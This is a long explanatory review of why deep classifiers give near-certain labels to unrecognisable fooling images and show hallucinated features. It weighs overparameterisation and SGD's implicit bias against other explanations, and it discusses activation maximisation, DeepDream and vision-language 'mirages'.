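# Overparameterisation and stochastic gradient descent as explanations of confident misclassification and hallucinated features in deep networks

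## Background: parameters, training and what a classifier's confidence means

A deep image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program labels a collection of example pictures correctly. Classifiers are accurate on ordinary photographs but also make errors that no person would make. They can give a familiar label to a picture of static or abstract pattern with more than 99% confidence. Images that people do not recognise but a network labels with high confidence are called fooling images. Researchers have made them since 2014 and still can. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) shows noise images that a standard network labels "cat"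 with over 90% confidence. Units inside a network can make a similar error. A unit that normally responds to fur or wheels, for example, can respond strongly to an input in which people find nothing of the kind, and this response is called a hallucinated feature.

One possible explanation for these errors is the way the networks are built and trained. A network has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than its training images can determine, and the usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), ends at one of the many combinations that fit. Both statements are true of most modern classifiers, but that doesn't show that either property causes the errors, and one might do so without the other.

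### Images, logits and confidence

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. If every number lies between 0 and 1, an image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. This space contains every possible photograph of that size, but nearly all of it is static, so drawing the 3,072 numbers at random is extremely unlikely to produce a picture of a cat.

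A classifier is a function on this space. Maji (2026), in a university lecture, writes it as f(x, W), where x is the image and W stands for the parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. It outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. In the simplest case, softmax regression, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A deep network puts many layers of weighted sums between the pixels and the logits, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. The most common step, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

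Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For ten classes with logits z₁ to z₁₀, the probability of class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

and the network's confidence is the largest of the ten. A worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has three classes (cat, chicken and dog) with logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09, so chicken gets 9.03 / 13.09, or 69%.

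The 69% reflects only how far the chicken logit exceeds the other two. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave it unchanged, because the formula depends only on the differences between them. A picture can therefore get a high confidence for "chicken" while looking very little like a chicken. A photograph of a teapot would also get three probabilities that sum to one, since the formula has no option for "none of these". Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying all three by four raises it from 69% to 99% without changing their order.

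### Training by stochastic gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error, and for classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example the loss is 0.37 if the picture really shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. SGD lowers the average loss by repeating one small step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

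Here θ is the full list of parameters, η is the step size, and L(θₜ; Bₜ) is the average loss on a small batch Bₜ of training images. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so the minus sign makes the step go in the direction that lowers it fastest. The starting values θ₀ are random, and a new random batch is drawn at each step. Everything else is deterministic. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses a common setup of 128-image batches and 200 passes through the data to train a large classifier named WRN-28-10. With 50,000 images, that is about 78,000 steps.

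The loss consists of one term for each training image, so it does not cover other inputs, such as static. The labels are its only record of what people see in a picture.

### More parameters than the data can pin down

The MNIST collection holds 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Softmax regression on images of this size has 7,850 parameters (784 × 10 weights and 10 constants), and no choice of values for them labels every training digit correctly. Accuracy improves slowly with size. In *Training Networks in Random Subspaces*, Greydanus (2017) got 94.5% on test digits from a small network with 12,730 parameters and lists a larger one with 3.27 million that reaches 99.2%. Modern classifiers are much larger. WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, or 730 for every training image in CIFAR-10.

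A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example, so many different parameter settings fit equally well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that 2n + d weights are enough for a two-layer ReLU network to fit any n distinct points in d dimensions exactly, whatever their target values. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights.

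The construction produces a network that is plainly useless despite fitting every training image. It starts with a direction in image space along which no two of the n training images have the same position, and reduces each image to its position along that direction. The network has n ReLU units, with one threshold just below each position, and its output is a weighted sum of the units. The weights can be found one at a time, from the lowest position to the highest, because each corrects the output at its own image without changing the output at earlier ones. The network then gives the correct value for every training image, so it is perfect by the only measure used in training. But any change to an image that preserves its position along the chosen direction, however drastic, has no effect on the output.

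### Networks that memorise random labels

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that SGD would find them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. This removed any relation between picture and label, so a network could fit the training labels only by memorising them. They did not change the step sizes or other settings. The table gives their results without the usual measures against memorisation, such as randomly cropping the images or penalising large weights. All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly.

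| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

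Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in the image, whereas a perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of test images correctly. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started fitting them sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. One exception was AlexNet with a penalty on large weights, which failed to fit the random labels at all.

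The same design and algorithm that do well on photographs can also fit meaningless data almost perfectly, so it is hard to argue that the network succeeds on photographs because its design rules out silly functions. A perfect training score therefore gives no assurance about images outside the training set. The table also shows that parameter count cannot explain how well a network does on new photographs, since Small Inception and the deeper perceptron have nearly the same number of parameters and both fit the true labels perfectly, yet score 33 points apart.

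### What selects among the settings that fit

Some differences between parameter settings in an overparameterised network are harmless. For example, swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the function. The differences that matter are between settings that give the same outputs on the training images but different outputs elsewhere, which a model with two weights can illustrate.

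Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 2) with target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, among them (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). On the new input (2, −1) these three give 10, 5 and 0, so the training example does not determine the output there. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by some multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the starting weights determine which solution training reaches. From a start at (0, 0), training ends at (1, 2), the shortest of all the vectors that fit. From a start at (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1). In both cases training leaves the output on the new input at its starting value, which is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second.

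Zhang and colleagues showed that when SGD trains a linear model starting from zero, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. This is an example of implicit bias, a training algorithm's preference for certain solutions when the objective includes no such preference. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022), a survey of the field, explains why theorists think implicit bias must exist in deep networks too. Most parameter settings that fit the training data do badly on new data, yet gradient methods reach ones that do well. Theorems describe the bias exactly for linear models and partly for some deep networks, but it remains poorly understood for many networks used in practice.

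Randomness in the batches may contribute to the bias. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) cautiously repeats a common account, in which the noise moves the weights out of narrow valleys of the loss and into broad ones. But the two-weight example showed a bias without random batches, so the randomness may contribute less than gradient descent itself.

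The network's design has its own bias. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a rule that draws the weights at random, without preference, from all the settings that fit the training data. They prove that this rule still does well on new data, given enough examples, if some much smaller network could explain the data. A large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, so the settings that do so outnumber those that fit the training data but do badly on new data. The guarantee applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover static, which comes from a different source.

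Calling implicit bias a preference for simple functions, as much of the literature does, doesn't show that the preference is a good one. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, say they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual fitted model to its success on new data. An early example supports their objection. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images before fitting a minimum-norm model, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

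### The hypothesis and its two charges

The explanation of fooling images and hallucinated features now takes three steps:

1. The training images fix the network's output on themselves and in their near neighbourhood, and leave it open over the rest of image space.
2. Many settings of the parameters fit the training images equally well and differ in that open region.
3. SGD ends at one of these settings through a preference that takes no account of what people recognise.

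On this view, the label a network gives to static is a by-product of a choice made for other reasons. The first two steps are nearly uncontroversial for large networks, though a network's design also constrains its output far from the data. The third is true at least in the sense that human perception enters training only through the labels. But the hypothesis must also explain why networks are so often nearly certain about static. A preference unrelated to human perception could just as well lead a ten-class network to give every class 10%, which would be a sensible answer.

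The explanation makes two claims, one about surplus parameters and one about stochastic gradient descent, and evidence against one may not count against the other. The first claim is that surplus parameters cause the errors. If so, a model with too few parameters to fit its data in many different ways should be largely free of these errors, and they should get worse as networks grow while the data stay the same. A small linear classifier that labels noise with 99% confidence would be strong evidence against this claim, and so would larger networks that make the errors less often.

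If SGD is to blame, overparameterisation does harm only because SGD selects bad weights from the many settings that fit the training data. A natural test is to compare SGD with another way of selecting them. If networks with randomly drawn weights that fit the same data were just as confident about static, SGD would not be the cause, and the design or the data would be more likely explanations. The case against SGD would also be weaker if changing the training images or the loss stopped the errors while the update rule stayed the same.

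Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared the test accuracy of random networks and SGD-trained networks that fitted the same training images. They took 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, drew random weights for a small convolutional network until 2,000 draws fitted all 16, and trained 2,000 more networks with SGD. The random networks averaged about 83% on test digits. SGD reached 96.3% from properly scaled starting weights. It scored only about as well as the random networks from badly scaled ones, which had led earlier researchers to credit the architecture for nearly everything. Making the networks wider helped those trained by SGD and had little effect on the random ones, while making them deeper hurt both.

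Peleg and Hein did not test static, so neither result settles what happens on it. Their method also does not scale to large training sets, because random two-class guessing gets 16 labels right on average once in 65,536 tries, and each further training image doubles the number of tries needed. For a network trained on 50,000 photographs, the evidence on SGD therefore has to be less direct.

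## 2014–2015: networks give near-certain labels to images nobody recognises

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used trained classifiers to guide an automatic search for images, hoping that the image with the highest confidence for "starfish" would look like a starfish. Most of the results, which the paper named "fooling images", looked like static or abstract patterns.

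They worked with two networks. LeNet, a small convolutional network, misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test digits. The full-size AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, got 42.6% of test images wrong on its first guess. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*), or about 46 for each of its 1.3 million training photographs.

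### Three ways to make a fooling image

Two of the three methods used an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's outputs. For each class, the search stores the image that the network has scored with the highest confidence so far. At each step it copies a randomly chosen stored image, alters the copy slightly and runs it through the network. If the copy scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces that image. A single search can therefore improve images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once.

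The two versions of the search differ in what they alter. The direct encoding stores an image as a list of pixel values. These start out random, and each alteration changes some of them independently (about one in ten at first). The resulting images look like television static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The search alters the formula, so one change can affect the whole image. The formula combines functions such as sines and bell curves, which produce stripes, repetition and symmetry. For example, passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other.

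People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures on the website Picbreeder, by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often resembled the breeder's name for them. So the encoding could produce pictures that people recognised and the network labelled similarly, but a search guided by confidence alone mostly found images that people didn't recognise.

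The third method, gradient ascent, needs access to the network's parameters. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

x ← x + η ∇ₓ p_c(x)

p_c(x) is the probability that the network gives to the chosen class c, and η is again the step size. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. When they also penalised large pixel values, the images became more recognisable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

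### How confident the networks were

LeNet was easy to fool with either encoding, and its median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations (rounds of alteration and selection). CPPN images labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

On ImageNet, AlexNet's median confidence in the static was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. Its median for the CPPN patterns was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Its median for real test photographs that it classified correctly was about the same, at 86.7%, so a user could not have told the patterns from photographs by confidence alone.

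The figure for static was low because the search was short. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. It also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes and the number of images tried per class.

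| Network | CPPN patterns, 2,000 tries | CPPN patterns, 50,000 tries | Static, 8,000 tries | Static, 50,000 tries | Single-pixel search, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

The smaller budgets match those used in 2014 and gave similar figures for AlexNet. With 50,000 tries, static fooled AlexNet at least as well as patterns did. The single-pixel search changed fewer than 4% of the pixels, so its images were almost entirely black. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static, but the networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of parameter count.

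All these images come from searches that try thousands of candidates, and unfamiliar images do not normally get such high confidence. Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at scenes containing none of the ImageNet classes and ran the video through a near copy of AlexNet. No class got a high probability, though the probabilities shifted noticeably with the camera's noise. The searches therefore show that confident errors exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are. Later work has measured [how much of image space a network labels confidently](#), and other experiments have started from random noise.

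### Was it overfitting?

Nguyen and colleagues first suspected that LeNet had overfitted, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. If so, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs should have been harder to fool. In 2014 the static images seemed to support this, but the CPPN patterns did not. After Gupta and colleagues ran longer searches, the static images no longer supported it either.

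The comparison is weak evidence about surplus parameters, though, because AlexNet has far more parameters than LeNet as well as more data, so the larger dataset did not mean a smaller surplus. The results within ImageNet are a better clue. The search had most trouble with cats and dogs, which have many classes in ImageNet, so the network had more examples of them and may have overfitted less. But the softmax could also explain the difficulty. To get a high confidence for one breed of spaniel, an image must also score low for all the similar breeds, which makes the search harder however well the network has learned them. Nguyen and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

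### Do the same images fool other networks?

Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different random starting weights and tested each network on the CPPN images evolved to fool the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, when chance agreement among a thousand classes would be around 0.1%. The two MNIST networks agreed on 46.0%. Agreement should be rare if a fooling image's label depends on which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network happened to reach. Agreement was lower between networks of different designs, where AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. According to an account on NVIDIA's developer site, a colleague also fooled a phone's recognition app by pointing it at the images on a laptop screen.

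Extreme confidence transferred much less well. Both ImageNet networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the images. Some of this drop is expected, because the search selected each image for its score on one network.

The agreement on labels is evidence against the idea that they result from chance differences in initialisation. SGD could still be responsible, because both networks in a pair were trained with it, and a consistent implicit bias would lead them to similar errors. Their shared data and design could also explain the agreement.

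### Retraining with a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make LeNet harder to fool by adding fooling images to its training set as an eleventh class. They started with 6,000 CPPN images, trained a new network, evolved images that fooled it, added 1,000 of those, and repeated the process up to a fifteenth network. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) lists the median confidence of the new fooling images at every round. It dropped noticeably only twice, to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, and was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

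The remedy worked much better on ImageNet. A new AlexNet was trained with 9,000 CPPN images in a 1,001st class, and median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network's error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Less than 1% of the training images were new and the algorithm was still SGD, so the training data made a large difference for these patterns.

But the network had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, not to reject whatever people cannot recognise. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The style of CPPN images is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits, which probably explains why the same remedy failed on MNIST.

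Gupta and colleagues also added a fooling class to their three networks, with weaker results. The median for CPPN patterns on AlexNet fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, and the single-pixel search still exceeded 97% on every network when they allowed it three times as many tries. The only large drop was for static on ResNet-50, from 79.51% to 2.60%. They retrained only the final layer and left the features beneath it unchanged, so their results do not contradict the large drop reported in 2014.

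### Dividing up the whole of image space

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the high confidence comes from how discriminative models divide up image space. Such a model learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, and divides the whole of image space among the classes. The region it gives to a class may be far larger than the part that the training examples occupy. An image deep inside the region, far from any boundary, can therefore get a high confidence even if it is nothing like the examples. In this hypothesis, Nguyen and colleagues don't attribute the problem to surplus parameters or SGD.

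A generative model learns the joint probability of image and label, which has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

The second factor, p(x), is the probability of the image. A generative model could assign a low p(x) to an image of static and so discount the label for that image.

A case with one measurement instead of 3,072 shows the difference. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and their examples follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct probability of B is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 1, in the middle of the B examples, it is 88%. At x = 5, where there are almost no examples of either class, it is 99.995%. The probability density p(x) is more than 3,000 times lower at 5 than at 1, but a discriminative model outputs only class probabilities, which do not reflect that drop.

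This model has a single weight, set to the correct value, so neither a surplus of parameters nor a bad choice among solutions can explain its certainty at x = 5. That doesn't prove that deep networks err for the same reason. In a network with surplus parameters, the training algorithm may still affect how the empty space is divided among the classes. Nguyen and colleagues could not test their hypothesis because the generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet.

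The hypothesis fits the look of the CPPN images. To raise the confidence for a class, an image needs only features that distinguish that class from the others. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one such element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence a little. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also points to the lack of a "none of these" option.

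### Can people guess the labels?

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They showed about 200 people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image, and asked which label the machine had chosen. Almost all participants (98%) picked the machine's label more often than not, and most people picked it for 45 of the 48 images. People also did better than chance on images that looked like static, and when simply asked "What is this?".

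Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who beat chance hides how often they agreed with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, two matches in 48 images counted as above chance. By that measure, blindfolded participants would have scored about 45%. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement and ran new experiments with four labels for each of ten CPPN images. In one condition the three wrong labels were random, and in another they named objects that shared a visible feature with the image.

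| Study | Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | CPPN | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | CPPN | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | CPPN | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | CPPN | Four labels, random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
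| Dujmović and colleagues | CPPN | Four labels, close rivals | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows suggest that people were guessing from colour and shape. The network labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano", and the other options given to people were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People had little basis for choosing among these four, whereas the network chose from all thousand ImageNet labels with more than 99% confidence.

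People's agreement with the networks also depended heavily on the image. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which of five fooling images for a class looked most and least like it, then tested another group. The second group did well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was at chance on the static that had fooled LeNet and on new noise images made with gradients to fool AlexNet and another network. None of the new images did significantly better than chance. Even when at least nine out of ten networks agreed on a label, people choosing between that label and close rivals picked it slightly less often than chance.

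Firestone, who reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* for the journal eLife, replied that the 2019 study aimed only to refute the phrase "totally unrecognizable", and that above-chance average agreement also refutes it. Firestone quotes Nguyen as conceding that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues accepted that modest conclusion but disputed that the agreement shows a meaningful similarity between human vision and the networks.

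The dispute narrows the meaning of "unrecognisable". People would not name the object in most of these images without a list of labels, and Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that they could. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but does not appear to be one, and a classifier has no label for that distinction. But people can connect something in many CPPN images with the network's label, so for these it is mainly the network's certainty that needs explaining. For the gradient-made noise, where people found no connection, the choice of label needs explaining too.

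## 2013–2017: networks made to show the features they respond to

Gradient ascent can raise the activation (output) of any unit inside a network, not only a class probability. From 2013, researchers widely used this method, called activation maximisation, to visualise what a unit detects. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) credit Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing it in 2009.

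### Activation maximisation

The procedure is the same as for gradient-made fooling images, except that it can target any unit, such as a detector in a middle layer or the logit of a class. It starts from an image, usually random noise, and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. It then changes the pixels by a small step in that direction, and repeats until the activation is high enough or it reaches a step limit.

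Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the classes of an ImageNet classifier. They looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit of class c and the second term penalises large pixel values. A linear classifier shows why the penalty matters. Its logit is w·I plus a constant, which grows without limit as the image moves in the direction of the weights w. With the penalty, the best image is w/(2λ), which is simply a picture of the weights. A deep network has no such formula, so Simonyan and colleagues took gradient steps from a blank image.

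Their pictures were understandable, though each mixed several aspects of the object's appearance. They maximised the class's logit rather than its probability, because an image can also get a high probability by lowering the logits of the other classes. When they tried maximising the probability, as the later searches for fooling images did, the pictures were less clear.

### DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, described a version that amplifies whatever a layer already detects, so nobody has to choose a unit. Google released it as DeepDream. The article *Feature Visualization* gives its objective as the squared activations of a whole layer. The loop is:

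1. Choose a photograph and a layer.
2. Run the photograph through the network as far as that layer.
3. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the sum of the layer's squared activations.
4. Change the pixels by a small step in that direction.
5. Return to step 2 with the altered image. Enlarging it a little each time gives an endless zoom.

Squaring the activations makes strong responses grow fastest. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a unit with activation 3 influences the pixels three times as much as an equally sensitive unit with activation 1. If a cloud slightly activates a bird detector, the first step makes the cloud look more like a bird, which activates the detector more strongly on the next pass.

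Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. Animals appeared in clouds, while towers and pagodas appeared along horizons, and birds and insects among leaves. People can see the animals in the finished pictures too, so these aren't fooling images. The hallucinated feature is the detector's faint initial response to a cloud.

Much of this content came from the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the animals in the clouds to a training set of mostly animal pictures. Their images of dumbbells, made by activation maximisation, included a muscular arm, and they suggest the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without one. If an arm accompanies every dumbbell, the labels don't determine which of the two the word refers to. This ambiguity would also affect a network with few parameters, so the arm is not good evidence that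 surplus parameters are to blame.

Other pictures repeated parts of an object. An image made for "bell pepper" could have pieces of pepper scattered across it but no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin, or that it may have learned the whole shape but the ascent adds more pieces because each one raises the activation.

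### Why ascent without constraints produces noise

Without constraints, gradient ascent usually produces high-frequency noise, in which neighbouring pixels are barely correlated. Mordvintsev and colleagues could not get a good image of a banana from random noise until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. The objective rewards only activation, and the gradient adjusts each pixel separately, so nothing steers the search towards images that look like photographs. The problem persists in newer networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain ascent often produces high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are correctly classified images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

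Researchers have added several kinds of constraint. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step. Another method, jitter, randomly shifts the image before each step, often with small rotations or changes of scale. Noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions then stop working, while an eye or a wheel still activates its detector. A third approach uses a generator, a second network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The ascent changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can reach only images the generator can make.

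Nguyen and colleagues write all these methods as one update rule:

x ← x + ε₁ ∇ log p(y | x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(x) + noise

The classifier's gradient makes the label y more probable, and the constraint's gradient makes the image x itself more probable. Since a discriminative classifier does not model p(x), a recognisable picture reflects the assumptions about natural images built into the constraint as well as the network's response.

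This mixture is still a problem in recent work. *VITAL* (2025) notes that when a generator is used, it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made constraints may add their own biases. But an unconstrained search may return fooling images, and *SALVE* (2025) still uses smoothness penalties and random transformations. Adversarially trained networks are a partial exception, and *Sensory Optimization* (2019) calls it surprising that their class pictures resemble animals.

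### How reliable are the pictures?

Running an image through a network shows whether a detector responds strongly to it, even when people see nothing relevant in the image. But a strong response to one extreme input does not establish what the detector responds to in ordinary photographs.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which studies a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised image activated the model's version of a face-selective brain area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face.

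Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the picture activation maximisation produces for a unit does not show what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit that detects, with 99.49% accuracy, whether the input is a photograph or an image from activation maximisation. The circuit passes on the response of a feather detector for photographs and that of a doughnut detector for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made activation maximisation produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of a layer without changing accuracy.

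These constructions support the first two steps of the overparameterisation hypothesis because they show that networks can behave alike on photographs and very differently on other inputs. But Geirhos and colleagues added the extra units by hand, so the constructions are not evidence that SGD produces anything similar.

They therefore also tested an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If a picture made for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 the average for photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the pictures scored close to 0, so the activations for a "cat" picture resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for a pizza photograph did. Similarity rose only in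 the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can reveal. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, knows those two values, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range, and no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. One unit might stay near its minimum for almost every image and another near its maximum, even though both have the same two extremes. This is a worst case, and real units may be more predictable.

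They advise using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. The pictures can still be informative. When *Probing the Probes* added jitter and made images for six concepts, including cars and horses, the images showed exaggerated features of the right objects and agreed with the natural examples.

### Patterns in white noise, without a search

The images so far came from searches that deliberately raised an activation. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports structured responses to white noise in transformers that learn from images without labels. The strongest components of their features formed smooth waves or grids across the image, even though the noise has no spatial structure.

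At the last layer, the share of the response that was the same for every noise image, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), averaged 0.22 for the DINO models, 0.68 for iBOT, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3. DINO's training loss compares whole views of an image. The other three add a loss for predicting hidden patches from the visible ones.

To test whether the patch loss caused the pattern, Lin and colleagues trained two networks with the same design, data order and random seed, but added the patch loss to only one. That network soon developed a strong fixed pattern in its last layer, while the pattern in the other stayed much weaker. Removing the patch loss from a trained iBOT model also weakened the pattern. The two networks had the same number of parameters and the same training algorithm, so these can't explain the difference between them.

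The pattern appeared in the middle layers of all the models, so the loss does not fully explain it. The pattern is a wave or a grid, not an object, but it also affects results on photographs. Scaling it down raised the base-size DINOv3 model's success at locating objects in one collection from 42.5% to 68.1%.

### Chatbots and images that do not exist

In discussions of chatbots, "hallucination" usually means a false statement, such as an invented citation, but a hallucinated feature need not lead to any statement. The two meanings are closest in vision-language models, which use words to answer questions about images.

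In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use a third term, "mirage", for a confident description of an image that the user never supplied. They put 200 questions about missing images to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average the models described visual details over 60% of the time, and for most models the rate rose to 90–100% with instructions common in benchmark tests. Without images, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks. They suspect that models learn to answer from the text because the text is often enough to get the answer right, but they did not identify the mechanism.

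Models can also report things that aren't there when shown blank images. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed models patches of a single colour and asked them to choose among five categories, including "a human face". Qwen2-VL chose "human" for all 400 patches. When told to describe 20 of them, it described a person every time, and it gave the same description with no image. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute these answers to expectations learned from language. SmolVLM, which has about the same number of parameters, never chose "human" for a patch, so size alone does not determine the behaviour.

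Chen and colleagues also tested CLIP, which picks the category whose text best matches the image. One version labelled 86% of scrambled images as human, compared with 19% of intact ones. The fifth category was "none of the above", which describes nothing an image could match. Without changing the model, they replaced the single text for each category with four and described the fifth by examples such as textures, and the figure for scrambled images fell to 22%. The problem resembles the lack of a "none of these" option in ordinary classifiers.

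In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some mirages come from guessing on the basis of the text and others from a false image represented inside the model. They suspect that reinforcement learning rewards both shortcuts. Simple classifiers could partly predict from a model's activations whether an answer would be mirage-like, but this correlation doesn't establish what causes mirages.

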